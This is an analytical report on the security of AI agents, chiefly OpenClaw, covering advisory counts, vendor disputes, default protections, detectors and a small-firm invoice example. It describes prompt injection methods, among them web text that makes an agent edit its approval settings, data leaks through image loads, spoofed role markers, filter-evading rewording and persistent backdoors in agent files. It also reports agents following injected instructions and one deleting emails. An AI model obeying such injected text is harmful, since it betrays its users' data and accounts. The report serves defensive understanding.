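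OpenClaw counted 535 published advisories by April 30, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 602 by May 15. If the mid-April and May 15 counts used the same method, the total rose by 132 between them, or 4.4 a day, only a little slower than in March. Reports after May cover individual batches, including Nayak's three flaws in July and 24 that an outside audit confirmed, which OpenClaw announced in September.

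CVEs give a much lower total. In June, Niu and colleagues put the number against OpenClaw in 2026 at over 130.

### What the number of advisories measures

The number of advisories published for a project depends partly on who is looking for flaws in it. AISLE, a security company, claims that its AI system found 15 of the first 73 published flaws in OpenClaw. If AISLE had examined a different project instead, OpenClaw would have had fewer published flaws, but its code would have been no safer.

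In the project's post, Steinberger complains that OpenClaw was an attractive target because finding a CVE in such a famous project helps a researcher's career. The project received 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30. By the end of that period, it had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. In one typical invalid report, a researcher described the agent's ability to run commands, which is an intended function.

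These figures suggest that unfiltered reports exaggerate the danger, but the maintainers themselves decided which reports were invalid. GitHub doesn't normally publish rejected private reports, so outsiders can't check whether any of the 746 rejected reports described real flaws.

AI tools now produce reports faster than people can check them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects with its Claude Mythos Preview model. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, and outside firms had checked 1,900 of them by May 22. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports, which had led to 97 fixes and 88 advisories. A flaw that a model finds in minutes can evidently wait a long time for someone to deal with it, although some of the remaining reports were probably too recent for a fix.

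The model was also poor at judging severity. It rated eight of the 27 flaws with CVEs as critical, but only one was still rated critical after review. One rating dropped from critical to low because an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password. A model can't easily infer from source code how people will deploy the software. The same problem affects agents, since a flaw in one of OpenClaw's message adapters matters only to operators who have connected the corresponding messaging service.

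Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the advisories reflect real weaknesses in OpenClaw and not just the attention it gets. They wrote search rules based on 229 older advisories and tested them on 217 newer ones. One set of rules matched 66.8% of the newer flaws and another matched 75.1%, compared with 21.7% and 13.8% for standard rules. Most of the new flaws resembled old ones, so the developers seem to have fixed individual mistakes without fixing similar ones elsewhere. The rules also raise many false alarms on current code, and Zhang and colleagues say people would have to sort through the results.

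Even in this very public project, Zhang and colleagues couldn't find the code change that fixed the flaw for 130 of the 602 advisories, or roughly one in five. In those cases, an outsider can't easily compare the code before and after the fix.

### When a vendor calls it intended behaviour

Some reports never lead to a fix because the vendor doesn't consider the behaviour a flaw. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) encountered this after examining eight coding agents, five of them open source, in *Takedown*. Without the user's approval, they could make five of the eight run any command and four leak files from anywhere on the user's machine.

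Their paper lists 15 issues that they reported to the vendors. Two received fixes and CVEs, one in an open agent and one in a closed agent. The list marks three others as duplicates of earlier reports (two, according to the text) and the remaining ten only as reported. Nine of the 15 were in closed agents, but the study included only three closed agents, which is too few to compare the two groups.

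The list leaves out the issues that vendors called intended behaviour and declined to fix, and the paper does not give a count of them. The vendors' main reason was that their security rules don't cover attacks that the user starts, for example by asking the agent to read a page with an injection on it. Lee and colleagues reply that searching the web and copying a project are ordinary tasks, and that the consequences are severe.

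Their reply is convincing. A person who asks an agent to pay the electricity bill starts the task but cannot know what someone has planted on the invoice page. If starting the task were enough to disqualify a report, almost no prompt injection would count as a flaw. The vendors have a better case when the attacker must already control the machine, which was Anthropic's objection to Armadin's report on Claude Cowork.

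OpenClaw sets a similar limit on the reports it accepts. It is built for one trusted person per agent, and the project rejects reports that show only that one user of a shared agent can use its tools. The project publishes this policy in its repository, where researchers can read it before reporting a flaw and companies before sharing an agent among their staff.

Bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, can exclude systems that attackers use. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 but stressed that the payment was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side and that its programme excludes testing of the help forum. A company has good reason not to invite attacks on software that someone else hosts. But this attack started in the forum, so a researcher who followed the programme's rules would not have found the whole route that a criminal could use.

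Bounties can also attract too many bad reports. According to OpenClaw's post, the widely used open-source data transfer program curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of reports that sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could use.

### Is prompt injection a flaw that anyone can patch?

Developers who doubt that prompt injection warrants an advisory can point out that there is no faulty line of code to correct, and that retraining a model only makes it less likely to obey a planted instruction. In BrowseSafe++, an attacker who could rewrite the text succeeded on 314 of 1,024 tasks against even the most resistant model, and publishing 314 advisories would make little sense. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, which fits this view.

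However, the damage in *Takedown* also depended on ordinary code. In one agent, text on a web page led the model to edit the settings file that controls approvals, and the agent then ran commands without asking. The vendor could prevent this by blocking the agent from editing that file, however often the model follows injected instructions. Another agent could leak data through its diagram feature, because a diagram could load an image from the attacker's server. That agent's vendor did release a patch.

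Developers can also close some of the routes by which injections reach the model. Several of OpenClaw's advisories concern outside text that the developers had treated as harmless. For example, OpenClaw added the description of a Slack channel to the system prompt. Moving that text out of the system prompt doesn't make the model better at resisting injections, but it removes one place where an attacker's words had the same authority as the developer's.

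Both sides are therefore partly right. But a vendor that closes an entire report because the attack began with an injection may leave a settings file unprotected that it could have protected in an afternoon.

### What developers publish about their testing

One kind of test result that agent developers publish is the success rate of attacks on the model, such as the 1.29% Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.6 in a browser. These attacks test the part of the agent that outsiders can't inspect, but Anthropic chose them itself, and the rate would not have revealed the flaws in Claude for Chrome that were present whichever model the user selected.

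The second is an audit of OpenClaw by Trail of Bits, a security company, as part of a programme that OpenAI supports. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own announcement, the audit confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. OpenClaw fixed all those that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. Several had familiar causes, including a check that examined one thing while the software acted on another. In some cases, a task already running kept its access after the operator had withdrawn it.

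OpenAI is a major donor to OpenClaw, so the audit was not entirely independent of the project's backers, though it still listed 24 flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the programme's first week.

Closed agents sometimes get public audits too. Trail of Bits also tested Perplexity's Comet and published four injection techniques that could extract a user's private Gmail data. As with Brave's findings about Comet, outsiders can't check the code to see whether or how Perplexity fixed the flaws.

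Published results can also show where a protection falls short. Trail of Bits reports that it bypassed the automatic detector OpenClaw's marketplace uses to catch malicious skills. The detector also wrongly marks some skills as suspicious. By the project's own count, authors' appeals against such errors made up about 460 of the more than 700 moderation issues its team closed in a month.

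## Which protections are switched on by default, and what a deployer must add

By default, OpenClaw's server rejects unknown users, but its agent runs commands without a sandbox. The other agents also come with some protections on and others off. In this table, "on" means a control works without any action by the user, and "optional" means the user has to set it up. "Undisclosed" means OpenAI's launch announcement didn't describe the control.

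| Control | Browser Use (2025 releases) | OpenClaw 2.0 (August 2026) | Hosted closed agent: Operator (January 2025) | Closed AI browser: ChatGPT Atlas (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site limits | Optional | On for private-network addresses, optional for public sites | On, with a list that OpenAI chooses | Optional; the user can hide a site from ChatGPT |
| Confirmation before risky actions | Absent | Optional, for commands | On, for example before orders and emails | On for some sensitive sites |
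| Sandbox | Absent | Optional | On; the browser runs on OpenAI's servers | Partly on; the agent can't open local files but shares the user's browser |
| Separation of secrets | Optional | Optional | On; the user types the password | Optional, through logged-out mode |
| Injection detection | Absent | No blocking detector; labels on outside text are on | On | On, method undisclosed |
| Logs | On for actions, absent for security monitoring | On | Task history on, server logs undisclosed | Task history on, server logs undisclosed |
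| Automatic updates | Absent | Optional | On | On for the servers, undisclosed for the app |

The two closed columns contain the oldest information because they describe what OpenAI announced at each product's launch. OpenAI has since introduced the dots and can change a hosted agent's defaults overnight, so a customer needs to ask about the current defaults.

Optional protections differ widely in how much work they take to set up. In Browser Use, a developer sets the list of permitted sites in one line, while OpenClaw's sandbox requires Docker, a container image and several decisions about what to share.

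Closed products don't always ship with their protections on, either. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a sandbox that is off by default and covers only shell commands, not the agent's file tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user turns the sandbox on and it can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless the user has changed that setting. OpenClaw handles one such failure more safely. If the default container image is missing, OpenClaw stops the task and gives instructions for building the image.

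### OpenClaw 2.0's sandbox

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, according to its documentation, and TechSpot reports that it "remains off by default" in version 2.0. ClawBeat's summary of the Register article also reports this, but it wrongly describes the sandbox as new in 2.0. OpenClaw was already fixing flaws in the sandbox in February. The project's post about the release doesn't mention the setting.

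When on, the sandbox is fairly strict. Commands in the container have no network access, can't change its system files, and can't access the agent's normal working folder unless the user shares it. OpenClaw also blocks sharing folders from elsewhere on the disk unless the user turns on a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". The Gateway always runs outside the sandbox.

In "non-main" mode, OpenClaw sandboxes group chats and other side sessions but not the agent's main session, which is normally the owner's own conversation with it. The documentation's shortest example of enabling the sandbox uses this mode. If a user copies the example and then asks the agent, in the main session, to read a supplier's email, any commands the email triggers will run outside the sandbox. The "all" mode sandboxes the main session too, except for tools that the user has explicitly allowed to run outside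 the sandbox.

### What OpenClaw does switch on

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the project's defaults as conservative. On an ordinary computer, the Gateway accepts only local connections. On most chat services, an unknown sender gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and group chats must be on an allowlist. Help Net Security adds that the 2.0 setup blocks any network installation that would expose OpenClaw without a login.

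According to OpenClaw, the agent also gets a browser profile separate from the user's. A built-in alternative attaches the agent to the user's signed-in Chrome, but OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* advises against using a personal profile.

Two exceptions could surprise a careful user. OpenClaw's container images accept outside connections by default, so someone who runs the whole agent in a container for safety may expose the Gateway. An agent with the messaging tool can also send messages to other conversations and chat services, which gives an attacker several ways to send data out through an injection. OSV's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026) records another default, unsafe until this spring, that let the agent's browser open addresses on the private network, where people often keep weakly protected routers and internal tools.

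According to the security page, users who keep the defaults are "in good shape". But in an outside test of an earlier version, Shan and colleagues found that the default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios (cited in Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026, *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*). Version 2.0 may have fixed some of those weaknesses, but most of the defaults on the security page control who can contact the agent, and they do little once it has read a malicious page or file. The two kinds of attack that Shan and colleagues found hardest to stop were indirect prompt injection and escaping from the sandbox.

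### Detectors

A detector is a program, often a smaller language model, that examines outside text before the agent's model acts on it. If it finds something that looks like an injection, the harness can remove the text, stop the task or ask the user.

In AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking, a detector cut the attack success rate from about 25% to 8%. Those tests used models that are now outdated and attacks that didn't adapt to the detector. Against the adaptive attacker in BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues' detector stopped about one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

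Rewriting works because the same request can be worded in many ways. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a filter that looks for the word "transfer", which an attacker can avoid by writing about completing a payment process.

Detectors for malicious skills also often give different results. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that compared three scanners on 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and just 0.69% by all three. This doesn't mean that all the scanners are bad, because they check for different things. But an operator who blocked only the skills that all three flagged would let nearly all the flagged skills through, while blocking every skill that any of them flagged would presumably reject many harmless ones.

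False alarms are the main drawback of a detector. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, a task that involves 20 of them has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of at least one false alarm. If every alarm stops the agent, nearly one in five such tasks fails even with no attack.

OpenClaw uses a lighter measure that never blocks a page. According to OpenClaw, the harness puts text from outside sources between markers that label it as untrusted. It also removes the special strings that mark who is speaking in common self-hosted models. This removal is needed because, as *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) explains, an attacker who plants such strings can make a web page look like part of the user's conversation. The labels help only if the model treats the labelled text as untrusted.

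A warning in the system prompt seems to have little effect on task completion. When Saban varied the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed every task with and without the warning, though there were only 24 runs in total.

### Confirmation by the user

The harness can pause before a risky action, such as a payment, and ask the user to approve it. This works best when the user can judge the action without relying on the agent's description. If the request shows the amount and account number that the browser is about to submit, the user can at least see a wrong account number. If it shows only the model's description, such as "Pay the electricity bill", a hijacked model could describe a fraudulent payment the same way.

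The agent can also read text that the user doesn't see, such as the hidden instructions in IBM's test of a GitHub assistant. Eykholt and colleagues conclude from that test that user approval isn't a reliable security boundary. But the only approval in the test was a tag that a developer added before the assistant had done anything. Asking for approval of each change would have been a stronger control.

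People who see dozens of approval requests a day tend to stop reading them, so more requests aren't always better. A sandbox can reduce the number. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking about each one, because the operating system limits what they can do. A permission can also outlast the task the user had in mind. TechSpot reports that in OpenClaw 2.0, one-time approvals now expire when an automation's behaviour changes.

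Confirmation also doesn't stop attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, such as a false due date, because the agent takes no risky action that would require permission. And it needs a person at the screen, so an agent that works overnight will either wait until morning or run without this protection.

### Separating the planner from untrusted text

For an agent that fetches an invoice, the split design that Mudryi and colleagues describe could work as follows:

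1. A planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a fixed list of steps: open the supplier's site, download the newest invoice, extract the amount and due date, and save the file.
2. The harness carries out the steps that involve the browser.
3. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount and date.
4. The harness checks that it has received a number and a date, and saves them with the file.

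A sentence hidden in the invoice can't make this agent send an email, because the plan has no step that sends one and the model that reads the sentence can't add steps. The hidden sentence can still make that model return the wrong amount.

This kind of separation makes an agent less flexible. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, combines it with rules about where each piece of data may go. It completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The gap could well be wider in a browser, because AgentDojo's agents call tools with clear names and inputs, whereas a browsing agent often has to see a page before it can decide where to click. Each time a page's contents force a change of plan, whoever wrote the page gets some influence over the plan.

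### Rules about where data may go

A rule in ordinary code can block an action even when an injection has fully compromised the model. A simple example is OpenClaw's sandbox, which blocks all network access for commands run in the container. More detailed rules, such as allowing payments only to recipients the user specified, require the harness to record where each value came from.

Vardanyan prefers such limits to detectors, because a detector makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. One of Saban's less prominent results supports this. In addition to the tests behind his headline figure of zero, he ran 50 episodes modelled on an older benchmark of attacks that the agent sees on screen. In 5 of the 20 episodes with malicious text in the page's content, current models tried to do what the attacker wanted. Most of these attempts involved going to a page from which data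 could leak. The models' training had failed to prevent them, but login walls in the test environment limited what happened next.

A rule can only use the labels that the harness keeps, and agents tend to lose those labels when they write notes for themselves. If an agent saves part of a malicious page to its memory, the text later looks like the agent's own. Wang and colleagues warn that such planted content can keep influencing an agent long after the original page is gone. Zheng and colleagues cite a test on OpenClaw in which attackers used several steps to place a lasting backdoor in the agent's working folder. The attack succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that were very good at resisting a single injection, because the existing defences didn't track where the text in important configuration files came from.

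Rules also make legitimate tasks fail when those tasks require something the rules forbid. For instance, a container without network access can't install a missing program, so a skill that needs the program fails until the operator adds it to the image. Flaws in the code that checks a rule can also make the rule ineffective, as happened with OpenClaw's command filter.

### What vendors say, and who has tested it

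In a December 2025 post about Atlas, OpenAI said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It also described training a model to attack the browser, then using the successful attacks to train the agent to resist them. This is a sensible method, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that attackers who learn are the ones to worry about. But outsiders can't run OpenAI's attacker, so they can't tell how much the retraining helped.

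Some vendors claim to make other developers' agents safer. According to NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026), NemoClaw adds protections to an ordinary OpenShell sandbox by making most of the agent's files read-only, filtering out sensitive host settings, and removing compilers and network tools that an intruder might use.

| Vendor's claim | Outside test | Result |
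|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: attacks succeed in 1.29% of browser scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Saban, same model and GPT-5.4, hand-written attacks | None of 140 succeeded |
| OpenAI: Atlas is more resistant after retraining | None of Atlas; Zendel and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex browser | No conventional injection worked in 20 trials; false reviews worked in 4 of 20 |
| OpenClaw: users who keep the defaults are in good shape | Shan and colleagues, before 2.0 | Defaults stopped 17% of attacks on average |
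| NVIDIA: NemoClaw adds a substantial layer of hardening | Niu and colleagues, 406 attack tasks | With Claude Opus 4.6, about 22% succeeded, much as on plain OpenClaw |

Saban's result is compatible with Anthropic's figure, but part of it is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that fails at its task may also fail at the attacker's. The agent completed the user's task in only 28 of the 40 episodes based on attacks from earlier papers. No attack succeeded in those 28, but the method that gives Saban's upper limit of 2.6% on the true success rate for 140 episodes gives a limit of about 12% for 28. Claude Haiku 4.5, an extreme case, resisted all 20 attacks but completed only one of the 20 tasks.

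NemoClaw's hardening can still help, despite the results of the comparison. Removing a compiler hinders an intruder who is already inside the sandbox, but many of the 406 attacks didn't need a compiler.

### Collecting invoices at a small firm

Suppose a firm with twelve suppliers wants an agent to collect their invoices each month. Five suppliers send invoices by email and seven publish them on password-protected websites. The agent should save each file and list the amounts and due dates, and a bookkeeper will make the payments.

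The firm can remove much of the danger before choosing an agent. A mail rule can move the five emailed invoices to a folder without a language model. For the websites, the firm can ask each supplier for a separate, view-only account for invoices. The agent then has no password that would let it place an order or change the refund details. If a supplier doesn't offer such accounts, the bookkeeper may prefer to download that invoice by hand.

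The bookkeeper should also check the bank details on every invoice against the ones on file, and phone the supplier about any change using a number the firm already has. A forged invoice with a criminal's account number can work without prompt injection, so a better model or sandbox wouldn't catch it.

Instructions also need to be specific. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, that rated its behaviour safe in 58.9% of cases overall and in none of those where the user's intention was ambiguous. They also describe an agent that is told to organise old emails and deletes many of them. "Save the newest invoice from each of these seven sites and delete nothing" is a safer instruction than "sort out our invoices", and it is safer still to give the agent an account that can't delete anything.

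The remaining work depends on whether the firm runs OpenClaw itself or pays for a hosted agent with safeguards like Operator's:

| Control | Firm's work with self-hosted OpenClaw | Firm's work with a hosted closed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Site limits | List the seven sites and test that others fail | Ask whether customers can set their own list |
| Confirmation | Decide which commands need approval, then answer the requests | Answer the requests; the vendor decides what triggers them |
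| Sandbox | Set up a separate machine, build the image, choose the "all" mode, share only the invoice folder | None for the agent; move the files from the service to the firm |
| Secrets | Log in by hand in the agent's own browser profile; remove old plain-text keys | Log in by hand when the agent asks |
| Injection detection | Choose a resistant model; add a detector or accept having none | None, but the firm can't measure how well it works |
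| Logs | Store, protect and read them | Ask what the vendor keeps and for how long |
| Updates | Back up, install, check the settings and test a download | None, but watch for changes in behaviour |

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance on OpenClaw would add to the middle column. Besides a dedicated virtual machine or separate computer, it recommends credentials created only for the agent, access only to non-sensitive data, continuous monitoring and a plan for rebuilding the machine. For supplier invoices, the more practical reading is that the machine should hold only invoices, with no payroll files and no access to the firm's main mailbox. A stricter reading might keep the agent from handling invoices at all, because they contain prices and bank details.

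If the firm runs OpenClaw's official container image on its separate machine, it has to restrict the Gateway's connections, because the image doesn't limit them to the local machine by default. It should also confine the agent's messages to the one conversation with the bookkeeper. OpenClaw has a command that checks an installation's security settings, and running it after every change would catch some mistakes. The job needs only a browser and a folder, so the firm can easily avoid installing skills from ClawHub.

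ETV Bharat reports that 2.0 is limited to a single operator or team. Two bookkeepers who already see the same invoices can reasonably share a Gateway, but if the sales staff also want an agent, the firm should give them a separate Gateway with its own credentials.

Self-hosting could keep the invoices entirely within the firm, but only if the model runs there too. For small models, OpenClaw recommends sandboxing every session and turning off web browsing unless the firm tightly controls what the agent reads. The firm doesn't have that control over seven suppliers' websites, so it may have to choose between a small local model that keeps the invoices private and a stronger remote one that is more likely to resist a prompt injection in them.

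Zheng and colleagues offer a skill that applies many of the recommended settings automatically. It would save a non-technical owner a good deal of work, but the owner would have to trust another add-on. NemoClaw comes with much of the hardening done, but the firm would then depend on NVIDIA as well as OpenClaw for fixes.

Updates probably account for most of the lasting difference in labour. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* is meant to make them less risky by stopping before a known problem prevents a restart and by offering a clearer way to recover. As an invented example, suppose the firm still spends 20 minutes a week on backups, updates and checks, or about 87 minutes a month. With the hosted agent, logging in to seven sites once a month, at two minutes each, takes 14 minutes. The self-hosted agent may need fresh logins too, and its total doesn't include setting up the separate machine.

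For a firm with no one to look after servers, the hosted agent is therefore the better choice for this job, provided the supplier accounts really are view-only. The firm can't check the hosted agent's safeguards, but it probably wouldn't have read OpenClaw's code either. The decision is closer for a firm that already employs an administrator, because it can enforce the site list and the sandbox itself and keep its own record of what the agent did.

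A closed AI browser such as Atlas is a poor fit if the bookkeeper also uses it for all other work. Logged-out mode can't reach the invoices, and logged-in mode runs the agent in the same browser the bookkeeper uses for the firm's bank. A separate browser profile, signed in only to the seven supplier sites, would avoid most of this problem.

Whichever agent the firm picks, the bookkeeper can also collect the invoices by hand for the first month and compare the two lists. This would reveal missing files and wrong amounts, but not whether the agent had also copied the files elsewhere. To check for that, the administrator should review the machine's outgoing connections during that month if the firm uses OpenClaw, or the firm should ask the vendor for a record of the sites the agent visited if it uses a hosted one.
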